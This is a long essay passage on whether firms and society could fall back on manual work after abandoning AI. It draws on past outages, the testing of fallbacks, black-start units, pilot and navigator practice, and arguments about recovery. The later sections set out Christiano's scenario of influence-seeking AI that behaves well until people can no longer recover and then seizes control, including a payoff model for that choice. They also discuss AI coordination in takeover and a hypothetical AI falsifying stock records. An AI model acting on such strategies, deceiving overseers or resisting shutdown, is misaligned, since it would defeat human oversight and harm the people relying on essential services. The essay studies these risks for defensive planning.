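| Ukraine, 2015 | Power to about 225,000 customers; remote control of substations | Breakers that people could close by hand | Field crews drove to the substations | None for those customers at first, then all of it | Power: 3–6 hours. Remote control: more than two months | A short blackout, then months of extra manual work |
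| Maersk, 2017 | Windows computers, booking, some port terminals | Ships, mainframes, one clean copy of a vital directory | Staff used phones, messaging apps and paper | About 80%, according to the chairman | Nine days to five weeks, depending on the system | $250–300 million |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Computers across the company | Smelters, backups | Staff and some retirees ran machines manually | About half in the worst-hit division, 70–80% after a week | Weeks for most production, longer for office systems | About $70 million |
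| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Computers without the software | IT staff repaired many machines one at a time | Varied widely; Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights | Most machines within a week | About $5.4 billion for large US firms |
| JLR, 2025 | Car production and many business systems | Factory workforce, suppliers' plants | Staff restarted systems in stages | No cars for about five weeks | Restart from 8 October, normal output by mid-November | About £1.9 billion for the British economy |

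These figures aren't strictly comparable. Many come from the companies themselves, and "output" means electricity in one row and shipping containers in another. The CrowdStrike cost is an estimate by the insurer Parametrix for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The JLR cost comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, and includes losses at suppliers and dealers.

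### How Ukraine's distributors restored power

At about half past three on 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity distributor saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open the circuit breakers at their substations. Intruders attacked two more distributors within about half an hour. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the total at more than 50 substations. An earlier study, SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), gives a minimum of 27 and adds that the true number is probably higher. (SANS trains security specialists, and E-ISAC shares information about threats among North American electricity companies.)

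The distributors sent crews to the substations, who switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS. One distributor, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations at about 3:35 p.m. and had reconnected all 80,000 affected customers by 6:56.

The attackers had tried to prevent a quick repair. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an official US account based on interviews with the companies, describes how they wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and corrupted the firmware of devices that carried commands to the substations. They also flooded at least one call centre with thousands of calls. Even with working computers, operators could not have closed a breaker remotely, but the attackers had no way to stop a technician from closing it by hand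 at the substation.

The crews also had a fairly simple job. As SANS explains, a distribution network can keep supplying power after losing its control system, because the breakers stay closed until something opens them. The attack didn't disable the national grid, which went on matching supply to demand. Once the crews had undone the harmful change at each substation, the power flowed with little further attention. A food distributor's planners have to make new decisions every day, so the Ukrainian recovery is weaker evidence about them than about equipment that can run unattended.

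The distributors had the crews and breakers they needed to restore power within hours, but more than two months later they still couldn't operate the breakers remotely, and crews were running the substations by hand. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the companies didn't trust their networks enough to return to normal operation.

Manual operation on that scale can require a lot of people. If each of 50 substations needed one person on site around the clock, the distributors would need 50 × 168 / 40 = 210 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. They may have managed with far fewer, since a crew can look after several sites. But a utility that had cut its field staff to a few dozen might close all the breakers on the first day and still struggle to keep operating by hand for two months.

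SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation may not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Suppose ten crews each need an hour per substation, including the drive. They can restore 30 substations in three hours, but 300 would take 30 hours. The warning is an expert judgement rather than a test result, though some American politicians took the same lesson from the attack. *Heinrich renews push to protect energy grid from cyber attacks*, from Senator Heinrich's office, describes a bill to study whether "retro" technology, such as analogue devices, could protect the most important parts of the US grid.

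The distributors were also lucky with their customers and the weather. Electricity companies store almost no electricity, so the bridging time depended on how long people could do without power. Temperatures in much of the country reached the 50s Fahrenheit (above 10°C) that day, unusually mild for a Ukrainian December. Hospitals and key government buildings had backup generators, and many residents were used to power cuts. People could tolerate six hours without power under those conditions, but the same outage during a hard frost, in a city without generators, could have killed people.

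### How Maersk kept cargo moving

NotPetya reached Maersk through Ukrainian tax software. In an account published in Computer Weekly, Adam Banks, who then ran Maersk's technology, said it infected 55,000 PCs and other user devices and 7,000 servers within seven minutes. The ships sailed as usual. Maersk's chief executive said that affected port terminals couldn't move cargo for up to two days, but the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017) reports that Maersk's Los Angeles terminal was closed from 27 June to 1 July.

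Maersk employees took orders manually while customers were locked out of the booking system (Fortune, 2017). They set up WhatsApp groups within minutes and tracked cargo with whatever they had, including Post-it notes. At the World Economic Forum in January 2018, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that volume had fallen by only 20% and that the company had handled the other 80% manually. He credited "human resilience" (Ti Insight).

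The 80% figure probably doesn't describe the whole recovery. If Maersk's volume had dropped by 20% for ten days, it would have lost two days' worth of cargo, or about 2% of a quarter's volume. According to a company statement reproduced in CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*, volumes at Maersk Line, the group's container business, fell by 2.5% in the third quarter compared with a year earlier, while the world market grew by 5%. If Maersk Line would otherwise have grown with the market, it lost about 7% of its volume, equivalent to a 20% drop lasting about a month. This is a rough upper estimate, because Maersk Line might have grown more slowly than the market anyway. But most of the financial damage also came in July and August, according to the statement, well after the first ten days.

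Maersk's staff could work by hand in 2017 partly because they had never entirely stopped. In Maersk's *Annual Magazine 2017/18*, Snabe wrote that the processes behind container shipping "remain largely manual, paper-based". A single container could involve up to 30 parties, who might communicate 200 times. He was criticizing this and wanted to replace the paper with digital services. That would probably save money in normal weeks, but it would also remove some of the practice that staff and customers relied on during the outage.

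The rebuild depended on luck. Maersk had about 150 *domain controllers*, servers that keep track of who may use which systems. They copied their data to one another, so any one could replace the rest. Bekker (2018), drawing on Wired's account, explains that Maersk had no plan for losing all of them at once. NotPetya wiped every controller except one, which a power cut had taken offline. Bekker places the surviving controller in Ghana, but Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports Banks's recollection that it was in Lagos, Nigeria.

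A calculation with made-up assumptions gives some idea of how lucky this was. Suppose ten of the 150 controllers were in places that lost power for two days a year, at unrelated times, and the others never went offline. The chance that at least one was offline at the moment of the attack would be about 5%. Keeping a single copy on a disc in a cupboard would have raised the chance of having an intact copy to nearly 100%. In Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, the security chief, Andy Powell, says "We were lucky" and calls offline backup critical.

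NotPetya also did not damage Maersk's mainframes, Linux machines and storage network, because it attacked Windows. The backups were therefore intact, although the index that listed them was on an infected server.

Accounts differ on how quickly Maersk rebuilt its systems. Snabe said Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job that would normally take six months. Banks's timeline in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* shows only 2,000 new laptops built between the fourth and ninth days. Deloitte, the consulting firm that helped with the rebuild, says the core systems and more than 60,000 laptops took five weeks. Perhaps ten days was enough for the essentials and the rest took until the fifth week. The lost business and the rebuild cost Maersk $250–300 million, just under 1% of its revenue that year.

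Deloitte also reports that restarting "the world's most automated terminal" took nine days, about twice as long as the closure in Los Angeles. Both terminals belonged to the same company and were hit by the same malware in the same week, so this is some of the best evidence here that automation slows recovery. But it comes from only one automated terminal, which may have lost more equipment than the one in Los Angeles.

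For Maersk's customers, the bridging time came from goods in warehouses and on ships that were still sailing. The day after the attack, Morten Imsgaard, an analyst at the Danish bank Sydbank, said the situation would not be tenable "for many days". Maersk got through about two weeks of disruption, so the bridging time was at least that long with most of the cargo still moving. No one knows how long it would have been with half as much cargo moving.

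### Where people could do less by hand

Norsk Hydro's smelters ran close to normal with more manual work, but production in the division that shapes aluminium for customers fell to about half in the first days of the outage, and the unit that makes parts for buildings nearly stopped. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, while the other plants fill orders for different shapes and sizes. Experienced staff could run the machines by hand, and retirees came back to help, but they also had to know what to make, so printed orders would have been as useful to them as their experience.

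CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes. By then the update had crashed millions of computers, many of which couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction. Someone had to start each of these in a special mode and delete a file. The repair was simple and CrowdStrike had published the instructions, so the speed of recovery depended mainly on how many people could carry them out.

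Delta took about five days to recover, longer than other large US airlines. It said one of its crew-tracking tools couldn't keep up with the number of changes. Staff could check in a passenger on paper, but assigning thousands of pilots and flight attendants to the right aircraft, within the limits on their working hours, was much harder. Of the five cases, this is probably the closest to the planning work people now give to AI. Delta fell behind even though it had plenty of staff skilled in this work.

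JLR still had factories, workers and a market for its cars, but it built none for about five weeks. A modern car plant needs thousands of parts to arrive in the right order, and people can't easily coordinate that without computers. Most drivers could wait for a new car. The greater danger was that suppliers would run out of cash before production resumed. The British government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to support JLR's supply chain. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the shutdown affected more than 5,000 organizations.

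### How far the cases carry over to AI

These outages give some grounds for optimism, because people did things that nobody had planned. Maersk had designed its usual approach to crises around ships and other assets, but Banks replaced it with one from the financial industry, where he thought crises were more often global. Within days, thousands of employees were running one of the world's largest shipping companies through messaging apps. Estimates of manual capacity based only on written procedures would probably have been too low.

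Losing an AI system could also be easier for a firm than losing all its computers. Maersk's staff had to manage without their PCs and office phones, while a firm that stops an AI system might still have its spreadsheets, email and old databases. It could choose the day and stop one function at a time. But a firm that suspects the AI system of tampering may not trust the spreadsheets, and in an emergency it may not get to choose the day.

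However, the sample is biased towards organizations that survived. Large companies have money and outside help, and they like to talk about a successful recovery. Smaller ones may close. KNP, a British haulage group, went into administration in September 2023, a few months after a ransomware attack, and about 700 people lost their jobs. Most NotPetya victims also kept quiet about the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times. The five cases show that recovery by hand is possible, but we can't use them to estimate how often it succeeds.

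The damage in these outages had well-established limits, unlike in the hard case. NotPetya could not infect Maersk's mainframes, and Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update hit fewer than 1% of Windows computers. People soon knew which machines had failed and could use others. We can only guess how far the damage would spread if a whole economy abandoned AI. Most firms made only shallow use of AI in 2026, so at that level many would notice less disruption than Maersk did, but that could change as dependence grows.

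It is less clear that the attackers' behaviour made these recoveries easier than a recovery from misaligned AI would be. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update could not react to repairs, but the attackers in Ukraine planned against them. SANS and E-ISAC describe these attackers as "co-adaptive" because they fitted their methods to each company's defences, and they damaged equipment specifically to delay recovery. In January 2016, Ukrainian energy companies received another round of malicious emails, although no further blackout followed. CISA concluded that operators should prepare for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process", which would also be good advice for the owner of a misaligned AI system.

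Ukraine's recovery therefore shows that people can recover from planned sabotage when the attacker can't reach the fallback. It doesn't show what would happen if the attacker watched the repair and kept adapting for weeks. Whether a misaligned AI system would do this is conjecture. Once people have stopped every copy, the system can't react, and they have to deal only with whatever it left behind. An opponent that adapts is therefore mainly a problem when people have missed some copies.

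Outside help was clearly important. Maersk had Deloitte and a public phone network, CrowdStrike's customers had CrowdStrike, and JLR's suppliers had the government. All of these helpers had working computers. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that utilities arrange in advance to share spare equipment and staff with each other. Such help is least reliable when many organizations fail at once, though Maersk still found consultants when NotPetya struck about 7,000 companies. It is unknown how many simultaneous failures would exhaust the supply of help.

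Past outages suggest but don't prove that recovery depends on people remembering how to work by hand. Ukrainian crews knew how to work the breakers, Maersk's staff handled paper every day, and some of Norsk Hydro's retirees remembered how to run the machines. These recoveries would probably have gone worse if nobody had done the job by hand for 20 years. But none of the cases compares similar organizations that automated at different times. The slow restart of Maersk's automated terminal and the skill losses measured in pilots fit the idea, though JLR's long stoppage could equally be due to the complexity of building cars.

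In most of these cases, people were also working to get the old system back. They could put off training, maintenance and sleep because they expected the emergency to end. Snabe called the rebuild "a heroic effort over ten days", and few people could keep that up for a year. After abandoning AI, workers would have to keep up that effort, or organisations would have to hire and train enough people to do the work at a normal pace. Of the five cases, Ukraine's distributors came closest to this situation, running their substations by hand for months with equipment designed for manual operation.

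## Why a lost fallback goes unnoticed, and how it can be tested

Maersk and Norsk Hydro found out how much they could do by hand only after losing their computers. A firm that wants to know sooner has to test its fallback, because a fallback can stop working years before anyone needs it.

### Why the loss has no symptoms

If the food distributor's AI system fails to order milk, shops complain the same day. But if a battery dies in the panel that lets staff drive the warehouse cranes by hand, the AI system keeps driving the cranes and every delivery leaves on time. Engineers call this a *hidden failure* because it has no effect until someone tries to use the failed equipment.

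A fallback is easy to cut from a budget. The two veteran planners' practice hours cost money every month but help only in an emergency that may never happen. A manager who cuts the practice saves money at once, and somebody else may be in charge when the emergency comes. The cut could be the right decision, but the accounts show only the cost of the practice, not the value of having the fallback.

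The emergency plan still says that the planners will take over the ordering, and an auditor who asks for a plan will find one, perhaps with a recent review date. The plan tends to remain after the planners have lost the ability to do the work, because updating a document takes an afternoon while keeping people in practice takes hours every week.

The distributor can easily see some losses without a drill, such as a fall in the number of planners. It is much harder to tell whether the planners are still quick enough, whether the old routing program still accepts the stock data, or whether the crane panel works.

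### How fast hidden failures build up

Let λ be the rate at which working fallbacks fail. If λ is 0.1 a year, roughly one in ten stops working each year. After *t* years without a test, the probability that a fallback has failed is

1 − *e*^(−λ*t*).

That is about 10% after one year, 39% after five and 63% after ten.

Now suppose the firm tests the fallback every *T* years and repairs whatever it finds. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λ*T*. On average the failure happens halfway through the interval, so it stays hidden for the other half. The fallback is therefore out of action for about

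λ*T* / 2

of the time, as long as λ*T* is small. With yearly tests, that is 5%. The same fallback is fairly dependable if somebody checks it every year and has probably failed if nobody has checked it for ten.

The rate of 0.1 is invented, and a real rate may not be constant. Skills also fade gradually, unlike a battery that either works or doesn't, so "failure" for people has to mean that manual capacity has fallen below the level the plan relies on.

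A test may also miss some faults. Lecture notes on standby equipment from MIT OpenCourseWare include a term for this, *Q*₀, the probability of a defect that the test doesn't check for. The fallback is then out of action for about *Q*₀ + (1 − *Q*₀)λ*T*/2 of the time. If *Q*₀ is 20%, yearly tests leave it out of action 24% of the time. Monthly tests only reduce this to just over 20%, so the firm would gain far more from making the test more realistic than from running it more often.

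### When several things have to work at once

The distributor's fallback needs at least five things: planners, dispatchers, manual crane controls, the old routing program and a correct stock list. If each has an independent 90% chance of being usable, all five are usable only 59% of the time. At the failure rate above, yearly tests would raise each chance to 95% and the combined chance to 77%. After ten years without tests, each chance would be 37% and the combined chance under 1%.

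As with the six premises of the whole argument, though, the chances are probably not independent. If all five things always work or fail together, the chance that they all work is 90% instead of 59%, so a shared cause improves the odds for a single firm.

A shared cause of failure is harmful across many firms. Suppose ten distributors each have a 90% chance of a working fallback. If the chances are independent, at least seven of them will have one about 99% of the time, and those seven can help the others. If a single cause, such as a fault in a crane panel they all bought, determines whether all ten fallbacks work, there is a 10% chance that none does. The average number of working fallbacks is nine in both cases, so a survey of individual firms could miss the difference.

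Shared causes also limit the value of buying more backups. NTNU's *Shock model*, a teaching page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives a formula for identical backups with periodic tests. For two backups, either of which would be enough, the share of time when neither works is about

(λ*T*)² / 3 + βλ*T* / 2,

where β is the proportion of failures that disable both at once. If λ*T* is 0.1 and β is 10%, the first term is 0.33% and the second is 0.5%. A third backup cuts the first term to 0.025% but leaves the second unchanged. Beyond that point the firm needs a different kind of backup, such as a forklift and an aisle wide enough to drive it down.

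### Power stations that restart the grid

Grid operators rely on a fallback of this kind after a total blackout. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators designate *black-start units*, which can start without power from the grid and then help start the others.

Many of these units failed during recent winter storms. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports in *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) that more than 150 black-start units had outages during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. About 77% of them burned natural gas. *FERC-NERC Blackstart Report* (Clark, Chasanov and colleagues, 2024) reports that 82% of black-start units and the units next in line to start in Texas were unavailable during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021. Neither storm caused a total blackout, so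 operators learned of the problem without having to restart the whole grid.

These figures are better evidence about shared causes than about slow decay, because cold weather hit all the units at once and many depended on the same fuel. Clark and colleagues count 248 separate outages, reductions in output and failures to start during Elliott, and only 23% of these were failures to start. A unit could start on a mild day in May and still fail in a December storm, so cold weather is a large part of *Q*₀.

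NERC recommends that operators consider testing units in extreme cold where they can. Units that can burn a second fuel should regularly start on it, and owners should identify parts they use only when restoring the grid. If a winter test isn't practical, NERC accepts a *tabletop exercise*, in which people talk through what they would do. The exercise can reveal a missing step in the procedure, but it can't detect a frozen valve.

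The study also shows that a mechanically ready unit might still lack fuel or permission to run. A gas-fired unit needs gas, and the gas system may need electricity. NERC tells owners of units with a second fuel to check how, during a blackout, they would contact the companies that deliver it. It also asks whether operators could still obtain waivers from pollution rules.

Testing one unit also doesn't show that the whole restoration plan works. In 2018 FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and its partners examined wider tests, which check whether a unit can energize the equipment the plan needs next. Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources* says the nine utilities in the study had enough black-start units in their plans, and those that ran wider tests used the results to improve the plans. Having enough units in a plan is reassuring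 only if those units would start.

Spain and Portugal had to use their fallback on 28 April 2025, when both countries' mainland grids went down completely. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, operators restored the supply even though black-start units sometimes failed. A fallback with enough independent parts can evidently survive losing some of them.

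Digital Substation, a trade publication, says mandatory black-start tests are needed every three years or after significant changes to voltage controls or protection systems. Testing after significant changes would suit AI well, because an update to the distributor's AI system could change the format of the stock data and break the old routing program overnight, even if the program had done well in a test the month before.

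### Pilots and navigators who practise without automation

Aviation regulators try to preserve manual skills by having pilots use them on ordinary flights. According to *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pilots fly by hand for only a small part of their flight time, usually at take-off and landing. The FAA wants airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least occasionally, and potentially an entire flight, if conditions are suitable. It advises against fixed quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

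The FAA also warns that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand are familiar and repetitive, so they may not measure skill at other tasks. It suggests unexpected tasks, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) recommends manual practice but advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots should do it on commercial flights. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. Practising by hand may add a little risk to the current flight while reducing the risk in a later emergency, and the two agencies weigh these risks differently. Both documents are advisory, although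 US regulations require airlines to train pilots in certain manoeuvres by hand.

The US Navy let the manual skill of celestial navigation lapse and then tried to restore it. Sailors use it to work out a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun, moon and stars with a sextant. According to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's university training programme for officers stopped teaching it in 2000 and the Naval Academy removed it in 2006. The Los Angeles Times (2015) dates the Academy's decision to drop the full class to the late 1990s and reports that the decision made national news. The loss was public, but satellite navigation worked, so there was little pressure to reverse it.

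By 2015, fear of cyberattacks had led the Navy to bring celestial navigation back to the Academy, but with only three hours of teaching. Since 2015, the Navy has also required every ship to complete a day's work in celestial navigation daily. Walter O'Donnell, who teaches navigators, asked more than 1,000 students whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half said yes. *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025) reports that most admitted it was the first part of the job they gave up when administrative work piled up. Someone who read only the Navy's manual would have assumed that the whole fleet practised every day.

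In February 2022 the crew of the amphibious assault ship USS Essex tested the skill by sailing more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California without electronic navigation on the bridge, doing the calculations by hand. The ship drifted five miles off course on the first day, then stayed within two miles for the rest of the voyage and arrived on time. Clouds twice left the crew without a measured position for more than 15 hours.

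According to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*, a separate team tracked the ship by satellite and said nothing to the navigators, but had orders to step in if the ship strayed ten miles or more from its course. This safeguard let observers test the fallback without risking the ship.

The voyage is good evidence that a well-prepared crew can do without electronic navigation for several days, but weaker evidence of how an ordinary crew would manage on an ordinary day. Caroline Chlaupek, the ship's navigator, had trained her team since the start of the deployment and had them practise on two earlier ocean crossings. O'Donnell came aboard to help, and the two of them spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge, which they could hardly have kept up for months.

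The Navy has since expanded its course for navigators from five weeks to seven. The Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* reports that the commander of the Navy's surface forces has also ordered ships to practise celestial navigation on open-ocean voyages. The 2015 requirement shows that most navigators can go years without following such an order, so somebody needs to check the ships' logs.

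### Rules that require a fallback

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, is perhaps the closest existing law to one requiring a tested fallback for AI. Under Article 28, a firm that buys a computing service for a critical or important function must have an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The firm must work out how it would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. Article 11 also requires firms to test each year their plans for continuing business when computer systems fail.

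These duties could cover an AI system that a bank buys to approve loans. But the bank could satisfy Article 28 by arranging to switch to a rival vendor's system, without showing that its staff could approve the loans themselves.

Hospitals have a broader but looser duty. US rules for hospitals in the Medicare programme require two emergency exercises a year. One can be a tabletop exercise, and the hospital can simulate a flood or a bus crash instead of a loss of its computers. A hospital can therefore comply for years without finding out whether its younger nurses can run a ward from paper charts. The kill switch bills wouldn't change that.

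### What a convincing test would involve

The distributor can measure how much ordering its planners can do fairly easily. Suppose it has 400 customers. It asks the two planners to handle orders for as many customers as they can without seeing the AI system's forecasts, while the system serves the rest. If the planners manage 80 customers, manual capacity for ordering is 20%. Hardly anyone outside the firm notices the test. But the AI system is still running the cranes and updating the stock list, so the test doesn't show whether the warehouse could work without the system.

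To test whether it can still operate manually, the firm has to stop the whole system. The test should start without warning, perhaps on a random day within a six-month window, so that nobody can print the routes the night before or ask retirees to stand by. Staff shouldn't use any other AI product, including the haulage contractor's booking tool. They also shouldn't borrow dispatchers from a competitor, because the competitor would need them if society abandoned AI.

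The firm also has to measure deliveries, not just whether shops run out of food. The shops' stock would last more than four days without deliveries, so a firm with no manual capacity would pass a two-day test that checked only the shelves. A test of a week or more would also allow time for tiredness and out-of-date records to cause problems.

Overtime should be counted separately. The two planners could do 26% of the old ordering work by working longer shifts, but only 17.5% at normal hours. The lower figure is the better guide to what they could sustain after the firm abandoned AI for good.

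Observers could protect customers much as the satellite team protected the Essex. They would watch stocks at every hospital and school, step in before any of them ran out, and record each intervention as a failure of the fallback.

No single firm can test what would happen if every firm stopped using AI at once. But forty distributors could run their tests on the same day, each with a tenth of its customers. This would show whether they were all counting on the same retired dispatchers or temporary staff, at much less risk than a full shutdown across the region.

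The cost of a test depends on how much the firm can produce manually. Suppose a normal day's output is again worth 100 and a full test lasts five days. At a manual capacity of 50%, the firm would lose 250 of output and its customers would use up one day of their three-day stock. At 20%, it would lose 400 and they would use up two and a half days of stock, so the observers would probably have to end the test early. Testing is therefore most expensive for the firms with the weakest fallbacks, which may be one reason they put it off.

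How often a test is worth its cost can be estimated too. Let *K* be the cost of one test and *L* the expected yearly loss from having no working fallback. Testing every *T* years costs *K*/*T* a year, and hidden failures cost about *L* × λ*T*/2. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*K* / (λ*L*)).

In the earlier example, a good fallback was worth 900 to a director who thought there was a 5% chance that the system was dangerous. If such a suspicion arises once in ten years, *L* is 90 a year. With λ at 0.1, a small test that costs 25 is worth running about every two and a half years, and a full test that costs 250 is worth running about every seven and a half years.

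If the full test is run every seven and a half years, the fallback would be out of action for roughly 30% of the time, even though the firm was testing as often as its own interests justified. But if *L* counts only the firm's own losses, it leaves out the customers who would go hungry. If the loss to everyone is ten times as large, the best interval for the full test falls to about two and a half years, so a regulator would have good reason to require tests three times as often as the distributor would choose.

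## Arguments that society would recover, and the replies

Few organizations test whether they could manage without their AI systems, and nobody has tested whether a whole economy could. People who disagree about whether society could recover therefore rely mostly on reasoning and comparisons with other technologies.

### How society could pass the point of recovery

Paul Christiano's warning about a point past which society could not recover comes from his short essay *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes two kinds of failure in a world that uses AI widely. He wanted to replace the familiar picture of one malicious AI system that takes its creators by surprise. In the slower kind of failure, AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards anything else. The food distributor's AI system, which keeps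 recorded waste low while food spoils, is a small example. The warning about recovery concerns the sudden kind, which Christiano calls "going out with a bang".

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI by trying out a vast number of ways of behaving and keeping those that score well.
2. Some of these may seek *influence*, meaning control over things like money, computers or armed forces. They score well too, because doing good work is a good way to gain influence.
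3. Developers struggle to weed them out, because a test that rewards systems for seeming trustworthy also rewards systems that only seem trustworthy.
4. The systems do useful work, and people hand over more and more of it.
5. Eventually, people could not recover if many automated systems failed together.
6. Influence-seeking systems then stop behaving well, because they have more to gain from a catastrophe than from cooperating.

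Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He worried that many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while few would match what its developers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly what people want before it is capable enough to gain anything by pretending. Overall, he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

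A system's incentive to seize control can depend on how likely people are to recover. Suppose a system gains 60 by continuing to cooperate. Trying to seize control gains it 100 if people fail to recover and nothing if they recover and shut it down. When people have a 90% chance of recovering, the attempt is worth 10 on average, so the system cooperates. When their chance falls to 30%, the attempt is worth 70, so the system does better by trying. Its goals are the same in both cases, so its good behaviour while recovery was likely would be poor evidence of what it would do later.

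Christiano expected the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. The distributor, for example, has three days of stock and can make 50% of normal deliveries manually, while its customers need 70%. If manual capacity climbs steadily to 70% over three weeks, the average shortfall is 10% of normal deliveries. The stock could cover that for thirty days, so the firm recovers in time. If a flood ruins half the stock and cuts manual capacity to 40%, the average shortfall rises to 15%, and the remaining day and a half of stock lasts only ten days, so the firm runs out before it can recover.

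The same emergency could also trigger the failure. Some AI systems would malfunction under conditions unlike any in their training, and their malfunctions would create unfamiliar conditions for others. Frightened people would make mistakes too. Christiano found it hard to see how people could withstand this without a large and possibly very expensive effort to reduce their dependence on machines.

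He was describing what failure would look like, not predicting it. In the comments, he said his median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Whether AI systems would gain from a catastrophe

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments on Christiano's essay that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose. He expected them to police one another and strengthen the safeguards against a catastrophe. As a comparison, he suggested that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup at the same time. This doesn't make such coups likely, because the leaders would need a strong way to coordinate.

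In the example above, a system that could gain 80 instead of 60 by cooperating would still cooperate even if people had only a 30% chance of recovering. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that a catastrophe might still be the faster or surer way to gain influence. The systems might expect people to take back control if the systems waited, or to hand over more power in an emergency. He also doubted that the systems would need to coordinate closely, since many Chinese military commanders had become warlords in the same period without doing so.

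Ngo answered that the important question was whether a group of systems could cause a catastrophe and benefit from it while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about which was more likely.

Ngo's objection is good, but it applies only to a deliberate catastrophe. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of computers by accident. A fault shared across AI systems could likewise force people to abandon AI, even if no system stood to gain.

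In a later comment, Ngo complained that the account was too vague to distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones. He asked whether AI systems would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure, and how well they would need to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. He said he now found the scenario less likely than before. Christiano had admitted in the essay that any precise picture of a catastrophe was very unlikely to come true. That is a fair reason to leave out details, but leaving them out makes the claim hard to test.

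Manual capacity and bridging time help determine whether a function can recover. When every system stays off, it can recover if manual operation reaches the level people need before stocks run out. People could measure both the capacity and the time for food or electricity. If some systems keep running and resist the repair, Ngo's questions about armies and cooperation still need answers.

### Stopping only some of the AI

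A government could switch off AI systems in stages. It could first stop the ones that write advertisements or answer routine queries, and leave the ones that run hospitals and food deliveries until people were ready to take over. Mistakes would often do little harm, because somebody could switch a tool back on the same day if a hospital turned out to need it.

A partial shutdown would also let people concentrate on the most important work. Suppose experienced staff could do 20% of the work that AI does in a region, and essential services make up a quarter of that work. If the staff could do any of the essential jobs, they could cover 80% of the essential work. The real figure would be lower because many skills don't transfer between jobs (a retired dispatcher can't run a pharmacy), but it could still be well above 20%.

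In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) recommends that data centres be able to stop one misbehaving system without turning off the whole building or cutting its connections. He suggests that firms limit what each AI agent can do and how fast it can act, log its actions, and possibly give it its own kill switch. Infrastructure operators could also learn to tell agents' traffic from other traffic, so that they could block only the agents.

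These measures are recommendations, and Jackson is much less hopeful about an emergency without them. One data centre may run systems for many customers, which makes a single misbehaving system hard to identify. He warns that unless emergency services and local AI firms have prepared, they may be unable to work out what to shut down in time. They may also lack the authority to do it. Firefighters can clearly cut the power to a burning building, but it is less clear that they can do so for a building that *might* house an agent disrupting the water supply.

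Essential services may also depend on systems that nobody thought to spare. Suppose food deliveries rely on 20 AI services, and officials have a 95% chance of listing each one as essential. If the chances are independent, the list has only a 36% chance of being complete. Officials could correct many of the omissions within hours, but a service such as the electricity grid can't go that long without a system it needs.

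Partial shutdown fails completely if the fault is in the essential systems themselves. The distributor's AI system is essential, but it is also falsifying the stock records. Partial shutdown works if people know what each essential service depends on and have good reason to think those systems are sound. Few executives in IBM's survey claimed to understand their organization's dependencies very well, so the first condition would probably be hard to meet.

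### Handing the work to another AI system

If one model turns out to be dangerous, people may still have others from rival developers. A replacement model could start work immediately, while a new human dispatcher needs months of training. It could also help repair the damage by searching a distributor's records for suspicious entries, which staff could check by opening the pallets. Staff could use the flagged entries without trusting the model much, although they wouldn't know what it had missed.

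Some support for this argument comes from the discussion of Christiano's essay. Carl Shulman, a researcher who thought Christiano had understated the danger of AI-controlled armies, argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned systems and undo much of the earlier damage. Christiano thought that even if alignment eventually failed, people would most likely have AI systems that could defend them against other systems for a long time. For example, a weaker system might notice early signs that a stronger one was tampering with its sensors. He expected this defence to break down eventually, but quite late.

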